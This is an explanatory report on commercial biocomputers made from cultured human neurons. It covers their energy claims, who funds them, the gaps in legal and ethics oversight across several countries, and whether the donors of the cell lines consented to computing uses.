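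Outsiders have already used it in ways the company did not plan. Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, connected the neurons to the shooting game Doom. Other customers have used the neurons' activity to influence a language model's choice of words, and have connected the neurons to a trading system, which Chong described as "not necessarily profitable".

FinalSpark has a similar business with organoids. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* gives the price of its Neuroplatform as 1,000 dollars a month. Subscribers can stimulate the organoids, record their responses and train them by exposing them to dopamine and serotonin, which brains use for signalling. Customers of either company can run experiments on living human tissue without handling cells themselves, so they may never deal with a committee that reviews such research.

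The Singapore rack is the first that Cortical Labs does not run itself. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, presented the 20 units on 6 August 2026. Its neuroscientist Rickie Patani supervises the growth of the cells, and DayOne, a Singapore company that builds data centres, supplies capital. DayOne says the partners are exploring an expansion to as many as 1,000 units in one of its commercial data centres, if the technology proves successful and regulators approve. At 200,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would hold 200 million neurons, almost three times as many as a mouse's brain, but in 1,000 separate cultures.

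DayOne has a reason to be interested even if the neurons never do much computing. Singapore limits new data centres. Its current allocation offers at least 200 megawatts, and companies that bring new forms of green energy may get more. A project that promises low-power computing may improve DayOne's standing with the government long before it handles a customer's workload.

### What the energy figures measure

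Early coverage, such as Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, put the CL1's power consumption at "just a few watts". Cortical Labs now says about 25 watts. Its figures for groups of units roughly agree, at 0.6 kilowatts for 20 units (30 watts each) and 850 to 1,000 watts for a full rack of 30 (28 to 33 watts each). The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* at first gave the rack's figure as that of a single unit, and corrected the mistake in August 2026.

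Those 25 watts include life support, since each unit has its own pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filters. The onboard computer that handles the signals is in the same box. The figure does not include the power used by the incubator where the neurons grow for months, or by any outside computer that does part of the work. In the Doom demonstration, for instance, a conventional neural network turned the game's picture into pulses for the neurons, and a second learning program ran alongside them.

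We also can't judge efficiency from power alone, without knowing how much work the device does. A 20-minute session of Pong on a CL1 uses 30,000 joules (25 watts for 1,200 seconds). A microcontroller that draws a tenth of a watt and follows a simple hand-written rule would play better and use 120 joules, 1/250 as much. Nobody can make this comparison for harder tasks, because nobody has shown a CL1 doing the same commercial job as a conventional AI chip.

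FinalSpark makes a much larger claim, that its processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips. Blackwell traces the number to a comparison of one synapse's activity with one switching operation in a graphics chip. The comparison leaves out the energy used by the equipment that keeps the synapse alive. A human brain uses about 20 watts for 86 billion neurons. At that rate, the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 would need around 50 millionths of a watt, but the rest of the machine draws half a million times more.

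That ratio would improve with more neurons per unit, because a pump or a heater uses little more electricity for two million cells than for 200,000, but Cortical Labs has chosen to build small units. Using power while idle is harder to avoid, because the neurons die if their life support is switched off, whereas a chip can be switched off when it has no work.

DayOne said in March 2026 that the first task in Singapore would be to measure performance and efficiency. In October, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reported that the energy claim still had no published benchmark. Zhou and colleagues state how much power the CL1 needs to maintain and connect to its cells. Their cultures also outscored a Deep Q-Network, a standard learning program, but both had the same number of training steps, so the result compares how much experience each needs rather than how much energy.

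### Who pays

Funding is small by the standards of the computing industry. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs’ push to commercialise biological computing* reports that Cortical Labs had raised 10 million dollars by the time the CL1 appeared, with the Australian venture firm Blackbird among its backers. In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, also took part. Gobi Partners, an Asian venture firm, joined in March 2026, and the Australian government gave the company a commercialisation grant of 245,000 Australian dollars. An Australian grant programme for intelligence and security research has supported Monash University's work with the company. FinalSpark is seeking 50 million Swiss francs.

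In the United States, the National Science Foundation funds organoid computing through its BEGIN OI programme. But medical budgets fund most of the research that extends what the tissue can do. The National Institutes of Health, for example, funded Arlotta's work to study conditions such as autism, as NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) explains. Organoids will therefore probably keep getting older and more complex even if every biocomputing company fails.

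### Is useful computing near?

Chong said at the Singapore launch that the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application". He named drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection, and argued that neurons can supplement AI where data are scarce. Brett Kagan, who has since become chief executive, hopes for robots that make decisions in unpredictable places. The company took a first step in October 2026, when its neurons steered a robot dog towards a target on a simple map, but *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the technology is not yet fast or efficient.

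Karl Friston, whose theory inspired the Pong experiment, is more cautious than the company he has worked with. He sees the CL1's immediate value more in experiments on living networks than in mainstream computing, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore*. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes a challenge to mainstream chips as "years or decades away". Arlotta and Muotri discuss their older organoids as models of development, not as processors.

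The disagreement is partly about what more neurons would achieve. Makers of large AI models have years of evidence that bigger models perform better, and a data centre full of biocomputers suggests a similar bet. Chong himself rejects the comparison. He said a chihuahua is not dramatically less intelligent than a Great Dane, and that what matters is how a network is organised and what body it controls. If he is right, 1,000 units will not be much more useful than 20 until someone works out how to organise the cells and exchange far more information with them.

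His four markets also have different requirements. A company that tests drugs needs neurons that respond to a chemical similarly to a patient's, and it can replace the culture after each test. This market could grow without any progress in computing, and Cortical Labs already advertises the CL1 as an alternative to animal testing. Fraud detection is much further off because it depends on remembering thousands of past transactions and treating the same transaction the same way every time, and no experiment has yet shown a culture doing either.

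## Which laws and ethics committees cover them now?

Several authorities oversee how a company obtains human cells for a biocomputer, but almost none oversee what it does with them afterwards. Existing laws protect tissue donors, embryos, and laboratory animals. Neurons on a chip belong to none of these groups, so most of the rules on the cells' origin stop applying before anyone starts to train them.

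A hypothetical company in England can illustrate where current oversight ends. It collects skin samples from volunteers, turns them into iPS cells and grows neurons on chips. It sells some of the finished machines and rents out the others over the internet.

### From the donor to the cell line

The skin samples fall under the Human Tissue Act 2004, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament passed it after scandals over hospitals keeping dead patients' organs without proper consent, and it still deals mainly with consent. Living adults must give consent themselves. The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) licenses establishments that store human tissue for research.

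The Act requires consent for a list of purposes, including research into disorders or the functioning of the human body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics places collecting cells for organoid research under that purpose. Collecting skin only to make computers fits the wording less well, but builders rarely face this question because they usually work with cells that someone else collected for research.

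The HTA's authority ends once the company has made an iPS cell line, because the Act excludes material made outside the body. iPS cells keep dividing in the dish, so the cells that later become neurons formed there and were never part of the donor. If the company stored leftover skin and iPS cells from the same person, the HTA's rules would cover only the skin.

Scotland's own 2006 Act covers tissue from dead people. For tissue from living donors, NHS Research Scotland accredits tissue banks using criteria similar to the HTA's.

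If the company had started with embryos, it would have needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which administers a 1990 Act. That Act stops applying once scientists have taken the embryo apart and made a cell line from it. A steering committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then checks the donors' consent and the ethical approvals, and approves each project that uses a line. Approved projects need no further approval from a research ethics committee. But the bank is not a statutory regulator, and researchers follow its 2010 code voluntarily.

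Nobody has to deposit iPS lines in the bank, and its committee does not review their use. A national committee may therefore have reviewed a chip with neurons from an embryonic line but not a chip with the same kind of neurons from an iPS line. The difference reflects the moral status of embryos, not what the neurons can do.

A company can also obtain an existing cell line, as the DishBrain team did, and so skip the donor stage, where the law is strictest and which builders can most easily avoid.

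### From the chip to the waste bin

No British regulator has clear authority over the next step, in which the company grows neurons on a chip and trains them. The Health Research Authority oversees research ethics committees for health and care studies in England. The HRA (2026) said in May that neural organoid research comes within its remit "if it involves people or their tissue", and that the HRA does not regulate the technical side. Once the company has its cell line, it no longer works with volunteers or their skin.

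A university laboratory doing the same work could at least consult a local ethics committee, whereas a private company may not have one. The Nuffield Council found that members of these committees do not always feel confident about such decisions because they have little guidance.

Researchers who experiment on living vertebrates in Britain need licences for themselves, their establishment and the project, and a local animal welfare body must review the project first. This would apply if the company implanted its organoids in rats. Animal law also protects the mice used to make Matrigel, a gel from mouse tumours in which many laboratories grow organoids, but it does not cover the organoids themselves. According to the Nuffield Council, one mouse yields about 6.3 millilitres of gel, enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so 1,000 organoids would take the gel from roughly 5 to 16 mice.

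When the company sells a machine, ordinary electrical safety rules apply to the box. If it sold the cells as a treatment, the HTA would oversee their collection and the medicines regulator would license their manufacture. Neither body has a reason to inspect a computer, because it is not a medicine.

UK patent examiners are among the few officials who may apply a moral test to a commercial biocomputer. Under the Patents Act 1977, they must refuse a patent if selling the invention would be contrary to public policy or morality. In 2011 the European Court of Justice relied on a similar rule when it decided that inventions that require the destruction of human embryos are not patentable. UK guidance allows patents on inventions that use iPS cells if they meet the usual conditions. But refusing a patent only lets competitors copy the machine, without stopping anyone from selling it.

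Even fewer laws apply to customers who rent the computers remotely. They use the tissue but never possess it, so laws on storing, importing or transferring tissue don't apply to them. For example, if a hobbyist in Leeds rents a unit in Melbourne and stimulates its neurons for a week, no tissue enters Britain, and the hobbyist has no employer whose ethics committee could review the work. The remaining limits are those in the company's terms of service.

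At the end, the company throws the cultures away. The HTA's standards for disposing of donated tissue do not apply to cells that grew outside the body, but the company must still follow the rules on biological waste, which exist to prevent infection and contamination.

### Germany and the United States

Germany's strict rules on embryos do not cover neurons grown from iPS cells. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create embryos for research. Under the Stem Cell Act of 2002, researchers may use only imported embryonic lines derived before 1 May 2007. A company or lab that wants to grow neurons from one of these lines needs permission from the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, which decides on each project with advice from a central ethics commission. In 2023 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, judged that the rules for organoids in a dish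 were adequate. It recommended continued monitoring, and specialised ethics review for transplants into animals' brains.

In the United States, the rules depend largely on who funds the research. Congress bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research on embryonic stem cell lines only if they come from embryos left over from fertility treatment and the donors consented without inducements. NIH publishes a list of eligible lines. No comparable federal rule covers organoids from iPS cells. Privately funded laboratories can do work that NIH would not support, within limits that vary by state.

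The Common Rule, the main federal rule on research with people, applies to iPS cells only in some cases, because it protects living people whose identity the researchers know or can readily find out. A laboratory that buys a coded cell line and has no access to the donor's name is usually not doing research on a human subject, so it does not need approval from an institutional review board.

Whether a biocomputing laboratory needs a review board's approval under the US Common Rule depends on what makes a sample identifiable. The Nuffield Council points out that organoids can never be truly anonymous, because they carry the donor's genes. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. If they decided that a genome by itself identifies a person, many biocomputing laboratories would need approval. So would thousands of cancer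 and drug laboratories that use cell lines, which is a strong reason for the agencies to hesitate. Even then, the board would be protecting the donor's privacy and would have no duty to consider the neurons.

### Australia and Singapore

These two countries matter most in practice, because the largest known groups of commercial biocomputers run in Melbourne and Singapore.

Australia's main research standard is the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. It covers how researchers collect and use human samples, inform donors, and report results to them. Further restrictions apply to embryonic stem cells. Universities and recipients of public research grants must follow the Statement as a condition of funding. A company that uses only its own money and existing cell lines can ask an ethics committee for advice, but the Statement alone does not require it to.

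Each state and territory also has its own tissue law. These laws are based on a 1977 model but have since diverged, according to *Human tissue laws in Australia*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison. The federal government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) to recommend ways to modernise and harmonise them. The ALRC's *Review of Human Tissue Laws* gives 25 November 2026 as the last possible day for tabling the final report in parliament.

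It was unclear whether the review would cover research. The background to the ALRC's *Terms of Reference* mentions tissue for "social, clinical and research purposes", but the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences (AAHMS) understood the terms as concentrating on clinical and educational uses. Its *Review of Human Tissue Laws* describes two submissions in which the academy urged the commission to consider research as well. A law that covered research but kept the usual distinction between donated tissue and cultured cells would still not cover CL1 units.

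Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 comes closer to naming such tissue. The Act covers research that studies disease, injury, human performance or certain cosmetic procedures, and that either involves an intervention on a person or uses tissue or health information that identifies someone. It also covers some kinds of research whatever their purpose, including putting human stem cells or human neural cells into animals.

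Neurons grown on a chip from an anonymous iPS line meet neither description. A fraud-detection service that ran on them would fit even less well, since it would not involve research on people. The Act also prohibits trade in human tissue, but its definition of tissue excludes material that no longer identifies a donor and that a laboratory has substantially altered.

The Singapore rack is at a university with ethics boards for research on people, so the scientists who grow the cells can consult them. If DayOne moved 1,000 units into a commercial data centre, there might be no such board to consult. Approval for a data centre mostly concerns land, electricity and safety, and the Act gives no obvious basis for a separate decision about the neurons.

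### What a committee can examine

In the United States, three kinds of committee might review work on living neurons. One, the institutional review board, protects research participants. It can check whether a skin donor understood the consent form, whether the biopsy was safe and whether the researchers protect the donor's records. It has little to examine when the donor is unknown. The Common Rule also bars boards from counting the long-range effects of applying the research as a risk, so a board could not refuse a study over what the field might later produce.

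Animal care committees look at pain, distress and the point at which researchers must end an experiment. They rely on what is known about a species, but participants at the Asilomar Conference noted that this knowledge could become unreliable if transplanted human tissue changed what an animal can feel or do. In a 2022 experiment, human neurons in rats' brains fired when researchers touched the rats' whiskers. In September 2026, another team reported that human organoids had grown extensively in mice and connected with their nervous systems. Animal care committees do not review organoids on chips, because these are not animals.

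Stem cell oversight committees come closest to covering these computers. American scientific bodies proposed them in 2005 for research on embryonic stem cells, and some universities still have them. Their members include scientists, ethicists, legal experts and people from the community. The committees could discuss whether to train a human organoid, but most of the rules they apply concern embryos. Whether they discuss organoids grown from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells depends largely on the institution.

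In *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Lius quotes the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely as saying, "There's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids."

Two organoids from the same batch can receive different oversight. If a scientist puts one into a rat's brain, a committee must consider the rat's welfare, ideally with help from a stem-cell specialist. If the scientist puts the other on a chip and trains it for months to control a robot, often no committee has to consider the work. The rat experiment deserves review because a rat can certainly suffer, but the chip experiment also raises questions, and the current system makes nobody responsible for them.

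Even a committee that took an interest would review only one project at a time. Suppose that one university approves keeping organoids alive for five years, a second approves joining four brain regions, and a third approves daily training through electrodes. Each plan is a small step beyond published work. Another laboratory then proposes combining all three methods. Its committee would find a precedent for every technique, although nobody has considered tissue that is long-lived, joined and trained all at once. Participants at Asilomar called this kind of review reactive because committees wait for researchers to submit proposals.

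Committee members are also still learning about the subject. CHANGER's *Material available* (2026) describes an online session in October at which a European project taught research ethics experts about organoids. The session included a talk on brain organoids, but participants worked through a case about embryo models.

### Guidance without legal force

Professional bodies and governments have issued guidelines to fill some of the gaps in the law. The most influential come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). These guidelines are not law, but many universities use them for local review, some funders require compliance, and journals check that papers follow them.

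ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts research into categories. Category 1A is exempt from specialised ethics review and includes work on organoids in a dish, reprogramming adult cells, and turning stem cells into neurons in flat cultures. Scientists should report category 1B research to an oversight body, such as work that makes early egg or sperm cells without trying to fertilise them. Category 2 research needs full review and approval, and scientists should not do category 3 research.

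The guidelines do not list organoids in the reporting category, although the Asilomar report says they require scientists to report organoid work in a dish. An organoid project that fits category 1A needs no special report, but scientists should consult a committee about how to classify new proposals, and ordinary laboratory rules still apply.

The society's reason is that it sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids. It also asks researchers to stay aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together. It does not state an age, size or number of joined regions that should trigger a review.

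The society's guidelines are much stricter about embryo models, which are stem-cell structures that imitate early embryos. Scientists must justify the model's complexity, propose a fixed time limit for growing it and report regularly to a committee. The guidelines set no time limit for neural organoids, although researchers at Harvard have kept some alive for seven years. Unlike organoids, embryo models raise the question of whether they could develop into a person. Still, the rules for embryo models show that the society can limit time and complexity when it thinks such limits are necessary.

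The categories depend on the type of cells, how they are organised and whether they go into an embryo or an animal, not on whether the tissue is in a closed loop or has learned anything. Connecting a category 1A culture to a game therefore leaves it in category 1A.

The ISSCR guidelines also change slowly. The 2025 update revised only the section on embryo models and left the rest as published in 2021 (ISSCR, 2025). Participants at Asilomar counted three substantial revisions in 18 years.

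In 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on human neural organoids, transplants and chimeras, which are animals that contain human cells. Montojo (2026) writes in *From Principles to Practice* that the report covered consent, animal welfare, oversight and public engagement. Montojo is president of the Dana Foundation, which helped to fund the report. The report's committee judged that existing oversight was adequate for organoids at the time, but that this would need to be reassessed as they became more complex.

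No date is set for that second look. The National Academies write such reports when someone commissions and pays for them, and participants at Asilomar thought the Academies might never write another on organoids. Since 2021 the field has gained devices for sale, subscriptions and organoids that live for years, so a judgement about the science at that time offers limited reassurance about the products of 2026.

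China has gone further than any other country in writing guidance for organoids. In April 2025 its National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued the *Human Organoid Research Ethical Guidelines*, which the Nuffield Council believes were the first to deal specifically with organoid research. They set out eight broad requirements. For example, institutions should set up specialised ethics committees and follow stricter rules for storing and sharing biological material. Donors should be able to opt in again when research takes an unexpected direction. Scientists who transplant organoids should limit the mixing of human and animal cells. Those who grow neural organoids should use several methods to watch for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity.

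The guidelines contain no numbers, according to the Nuffield Council, which relies on an English commentary on them. They call for limits on mixing human and animal cells but do not give a maximum proportion, so one committee could allow 1% human cells in an animal's brain and another 30%, and both could believe they were complying. Monitoring has the same problem, since a laboratory can record an organoid's electrical activity every week and still not know which reading should make it stop.

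The United Kingdom has no organoid guidance of its own. Regulators, funders and tissue banks have begun to write some, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026).

A United Nations document might also apply. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It does not contain the word "organoid". It defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that directly measure or modulate "the nervous system", among other things, in order to understand or influence it. Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* concludes that this definition is unlikely to cover organoid research, but could. One reason for doubt is that lawmakers have mostly had brain implants, stimulators and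 consumer headsets in mind, but the recommendation's list of examples is explicitly incomplete.

A biocomputer is a harder case than an organoid alone because it is a device with hardware and software that continuously measures and modulates neurons. It is unclear whether neurons on a chip count as a nervous system. The term normally refers to part of an animal or a person, and on that reading the recommendation does not apply. If it can also mean living nervous tissue, the CL1 fits the definition better than many headsets do.

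Little would change even if the recommendation did cover these computers, because it is not binding and rules for devices that read a person's brain are of limited use when no person is attached. The Stanford article suggests that lawmakers state that neurotechnology rules do not cover organoids for now, but leave themselves room to apply the rules later if nobody writes better ones.

### The gaps

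For a biocomputer that runs on neurons from iPS cells, these gaps remain:

- **No register.** British researchers do not have to register basic research with their own institutions, and nobody collects the information nationally. "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done," one group at Asilomar reported. Germany's Robert Koch Institute publishes a list of the embryonic stem-cell projects it has approved, so a public register is practicable, but projects that use only iPS cells do not appear on it.
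- **No duty on private firms.** Grant conditions, university rules and journal policies do most of the work of enforcing the guidelines. A company that takes no public money, has no university partner and does not publish can avoid all of them.
- **No duty on remote users.** Customers do not have to tell any public body what they are training the neurons to do or how strongly they stimulate them. Ten customers could use the same culture in turn, and no outsider would have a record of everything it had been through.
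- **No trigger for stricter review.** Reaching a certain number of neurons, age or level of skill does not oblige anyone to ask for a new review. If a culture did one day keep a skill overnight, its owner could publish the result or keep it secret, and the rules would be the same as before.
- **Poor coverage of flat cultures.** Much of the new guidance is about organoids, while the CL1 uses cultures that are flat or only slightly layered. The Chinese guidelines would cover a lentil-sized organoid that nobody has trained, but on their face not a flat culture that plays Doom.
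- **No control across borders.** Tissue banks in Britain may feel unable to refuse a request from abroad, even if the planned research would raise serious ethical concerns at home. A cell line can therefore leave a country with careful committees for one that has none.

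## Did the people whose cells are used agree to this?

Most donors agreed to research in general, and few had likely heard of a computer made of neurons when they signed. Whether their agreement covers this use depends on the wording of the consent form, which the company running the neurons may never have seen.

### From a person to a chip

The neurons usually originate from a small sample of a person's skin or blood. A laboratory reprograms cells from the sample into an iPS line, and a bank or commercial supplier multiplies, freezes and distributes it. A biocomputer company buys a vial, or receives one under contract, and turns the stem cells into neurons. It can repeat this for years because the stem cells keep dividing. Kagan and colleagues started each new flask with about a tenth of the cells from the previous one. At that rate, a laboratory that kept all the cells could turn one flask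 into a million in six rounds, so one person's sample could supply a whole industry.

Buyers of ready-made neurons learn little about the donor. *Biosafety Documentation* (FUJIFILM Cellular Dynamics, 2023) lists the source of one brand as donor 01279, an apparently healthy white man in his fifties who gave blood. For another commercial cell line, which came from a healthy woman, the registry hPSCreg holds a certificate that a review board or a US government body approved the consent form. That approval does not show which uses she accepted.

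Some builders do not know who their donors are. Kleinman and Hashemi (2025) report in the BBC article *Scientists grow mini human brains to power computers* that FinalSpark buys stem cells, made from human skin cells, from a clinic in Japan. The donors are anonymous, according to an extract that Renewable Carbon News reprinted.

The usual guideline for reusing human tissue is "consent or anonymization", according to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, so researchers can anonymize the tissue instead of asking the donor. Medical researchers who do this lose the donor's medical background and cannot report findings back to them. A biocomputer company needs neurons that work and has no use for a patient's history, so it has little reason of its own to keep a way of contacting the donor.

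### What the paperwork allows

DishBrain is one of the better-documented cases. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne supplied both of its iPS cell lines, which came from newborn boys. Some chips also held human astrocytes, which the team bought from an American company. Counting the kidney cells in the control group, one experiment drew on at least four human sources.

A newborn cannot consent, so any consent must have come from the parents. Kagan and colleagues do not describe it in their ethics statement, but cite the transfer agreement between the laboratories, to which the families were not party. An outsider cannot tell whether the parents agreed to disease research, to any research or to commercial use, though the omission is no sign of wrongdoing.

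Two entries from the European stem cell bank EBiSC show why those differences matter. For a group of lines from Cardiff, the bank restricts use to models of disease, in line with the consent forms that donors signed. A company that trained neurons from these lines to play Doom would be in breach. For another line, EBiSC lists no donor restrictions. Its makers started from cells sold by Lonza, which allows customers to use them "for any type of research". A university could use that line in a closed loop without difficulty, but a data centre that sold computing time would have to argue that it was doing research.

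Consent can also cover who may receive the cells but leave open how they may be used. *Generation of WTD, a control human iPSC line for genetic research* (Macklin, Runyon and colleagues, 2025) describes a line that comes with consent for public distribution of the cells and their genomic data. The line came from a patient with a mutation in a nerve-cell gene, which the researchers corrected so that the line could serve as a healthy control. A patient who hoped to help others with the same illness could end up contributing to unrelated research.

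### Does broad consent stretch to computing?

Broad consent is a donor's agreement to a wide range of future research that nobody has named in advance. The case against relying on it for biocomputers has three premises:

1. Consent covers only the uses that a donor could reasonably have expected.
2. Donors could not have expected companies to build and sell computers from their cells.
3. Some of them would have objected.

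If all three hold, a company should go back to the donors or use other cells.

Broad consent would be impossible if donors could agree only to uses they could have expected. Nobody who gave skin in 2008 could have expected brain organoids, a term researchers first used in 2013, yet few people would say that every organoid study of autism has wronged its donors. People can knowingly accept uncertainty, and Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024), in *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, treat that as part of a donor's right to decide.

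Consent still covers new methods that serve the purpose the donor accepted. A form that asked for cells for medical research would cover a new way to study epilepsy but not a fraud-detection service. DishBrain falls in between, since its makers used it to study how neurons learn and later sold computers.

Donors of older cell lines could not easily have foreseen that their cells would be used in computers. Luo and Xie (2025) argue in *Cerebral organoids and organoid intelligence* that donors may not anticipate biological computing, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers that it would have been difficult to foresee a few years ago. But the CL1, a computer containing living neurons, has been on sale since March 2025, so a bank that still collects blood with a consent form that omits computing is leaving out an existing use. Adding one sentence to the form would fix this for new donors.

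Whether donors would object is a question of fact. Hank Greely argues that broad consent is not enough for "controversial uses", meaning uses that some donors may object to, and that researchers should go back to the donors of cells they already hold. At least one donor will object to almost anything, including animal experiments and drug companies' profits, so his test needs a threshold that accounts for how many donors object and how strongly.

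The standard reply to this argument is that donors can't be asked about every use of their cells. Participants at the Asilomar Conference worried that highly specific consent could become unworkable and hamper valuable research. Britain's Medical Research Council advises scientists to consider generic consent so that cell lines stay usable for unforeseen purposes. Cloud access makes the problem worse. If a new customer rented each of Cortical Labs' 120 Melbourne units every week, there would be 6,240 projects a year to ask donors about.

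But asking donors once, when they give their cells, whether the cells may be used in computers would meet the objection without asking them about each customer. The reply is also weaker for computing than for medicine. A scientist who studies a rare form of epilepsy needs cells from people who have it, and may be unable to replace a donor who has died. A biocomputer company can probably use almost any healthy person's cells, so it needs only one willing adult and the months it takes to make and check a new line. Its new results would be somewhat harder to compare with its earlier experiments, but the company would bear that loss.

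Asking donors to consent to each project is also difficult because researchers cannot tell them definitely what more complex organoids might become. Kataoka and colleagues accept that consent may stop being valid if this uncertainty grows very large, but they still prefer project-specific consent. The legal review *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* also supports it, at least until larger surveys show what people think and why.

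### What donors and the public think

In early 2024, Kataoka and colleagues knew of only one relevant study of donors' attitudes to brain organoids, in which Haselager and colleagues interviewed 28 Dutch citizens. Many were willing to donate cells if they received enough information. When the interviewers asked about organoids that might be conscious, many opposed creating any with advanced cognitive abilities, and others opposed creating any that were conscious at all. They worried that such organoids would make humans seem less special, that people would misuse them, and that the organoids might suffer.

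A study of this size can show what worries people have but not how common those worries are. If one person in 20 objected strongly, a random group of 28 would include no strong objectors about a quarter of the time.

The Nuffield Council cites a qualitative American study in which some participants saw a neural organoid as an extension of the donor. The Council compares this with older research on organ transplants, in which some recipients believed that the organ carried something of the donor's "essence".

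Participants at Asilomar discussed donors who might fear that an organoid keeps their memories. They considered this idea scientifically implausible but emotionally powerful. A skin sample contains none of the brain connections that hold memories, but it does contain the donor's genome, so donors have some basis for feeling linked to the organoid.

People also disagree about how often they want to be asked. In a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought limits on generic consent could put them off donating. Some donors may prefer not to hear from researchers again. In a later exercise in several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent. They also wanted to know who would own the tissue and how any profits would be shared. The Nuffield Council calls the evidence on recontacting donors "decidedly mixed". Nobody has yet studied British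 attitudes to neural organoids.

None of these findings is about computing. *The ethical and legal challenges of cell donation for brain organoid research* (2024), a commercially sponsored article in Open Access Government, suggests that some donors may find it unacceptable to have their cells connected to a computer to play a video game, but it offers no survey to support this. Participants at Asilomar thought some donors might have religious or moral objections to "human-machine hybrids", or worry about the dignity of human neural tissue.

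A survey could test these guesses fairly cheaply by asking a few thousand people about the same neurons in three uses: testing an epilepsy drug, playing Pong in a university laboratory, and screening card payments for a bank. The problem would be commerce if people objected more only to the bank's use, or computing itself if they also objected more to Pong than to drug testing.

### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

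Banks have two main alternatives to broad consent. With tiered consent, donors choose from a list of possible uses. With dynamic consent, the bank stays in touch and donors can update their choices as new uses appear.

| | Broad | Tiered | Dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Lowest | Higher, because the bank must record each donor's choices | Highest, because the bank must keep in contact for as long as the line is in use |
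| Recontact | None | Only for a use that is not on the list | Routine |
| Traceability | General terms must follow the cells | Each donor's choices must follow every vial | The bank must also be able to reach the donor |
| Withdrawal | Rarely practicable once a line exists | Equally hard, but the donor can refuse some uses in advance | The donor can quickly stop new transfers, but not recall cells already sent out |

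Suppose a woman gave blood in 2018, and today a biocomputer company asks a cell bank for the cell line made from it. If she gave broad consent, the bank decides whether the request fits her consent form, and she never hears of it. If she gave tiered consent, she may have ticked boxes for genetic analysis and commercial use, but a 2018 form is unlikely to mention computers, so the bank has to guess from her other answers.

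A donor who gave dynamic consent gets a message asking whether she agrees to the new use. She may not reply, so the bank needs a rule for silence. Treating silence as refusal would make many cell lines unusable, while treating it as agreement would amount to broad consent for everyone who doesn't read their messages. Luo and Xie point to digital platforms that give donors continuing control over their samples and data, such as the British EnCoRe project. They also warn that such platforms can cause "consent fatigue" and exclude people who are not comfortable online.

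For at least some transfers, Japan's CiRA Foundation, which supplies iPS cells, publishes notices so that it doesn't have to contact donors one by one. Donors who look for these notices can find out where their cells are going. One notice covers two gene-edited lines that the University of Miami will use to make cortical interneurons, a type of brain cell. It names the scientist in charge, lists the donor information that goes with the cells, such as age and blood type, and has a section on withdrawing consent.

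### Why withdrawal fails

Donors can in theory change their minds, but according to the Nuffield Council, it may be impossible to act on their decision once someone has made a cell line from their tissue.

One of the DishBrain lines, RM3.5, shows how hard it would be for a donor to withdraw. Researchers inserted a gene that makes its cells glow green, and the Pong team grew many cultures from this modified version. If the donor withdrew today, someone would have to match him to RM3.5, find every laboratory that holds the line or a modified version, and get each one to destroy its stock. The first step may fail, because banks and laboratories do not routinely hold information about whose tissue a line came from. Even if every step succeeded, the published data would remain.

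Record-keeping is a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a donor's cells than biology is. A culture in a CL1 lives for six months at most, so if suppliers stopped deliveries and laboratories destroyed their frozen stock, the donor's neurons would be out of use within about a year. Transfer agreements could make withdrawal possible by requiring every recipient to report where it sends the cells and to destroy them on request. But a donor could then shut down a product years after its launch, so companies would probably want a cut-off date for withdrawal, and donors would need to know that date before they signed.

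### Who profits

Everyone who handles the cells after the donor can charge for them. Lonza sells skin cells, FUJIFILM sells neurons and Cortical Labs sells computers. In the best-known court case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court decided that a patient did not own the cells that doctors had removed and turned into a valuable cell line. It also held that his doctor should have told him about the doctor's commercial interest in the cells.

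Some promoters of organoid computing regard these questions as open. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova list commercialisation and intellectual property among the field's core ethical issues, and ask how consent could adequately cover a donor's contribution to "such novel intelligent systems". Luo and Xie ask whether donors whose cells help train AI should have the right to be informed, to object or to be compensated.

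A donor's share of the profits could be large because so few donors are needed. If one donor's cell line supplied all 1,000 units that DayOne may install in Singapore, at 20,000 dollars each, a 1% royalty would pay that person 200,000 dollars. But cells from almost any other healthy donor would have worked as well, and engineers created most of the machine's value. A large payment might also tempt people to ignore their own objections. These are good reasons against a royalty, but they don't justify leaving donors uninformed.

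### Where the debate stands

If a company wanted to put the neurons of a donor such as number 01279 into a computer, Kataoka and colleagues would have researchers ask him first, and again for each new project as far as possible. China's guidelines let donors opt in again when research takes an unexpected turn, so someone would have to decide whether using neurons for computing counts as unexpected.

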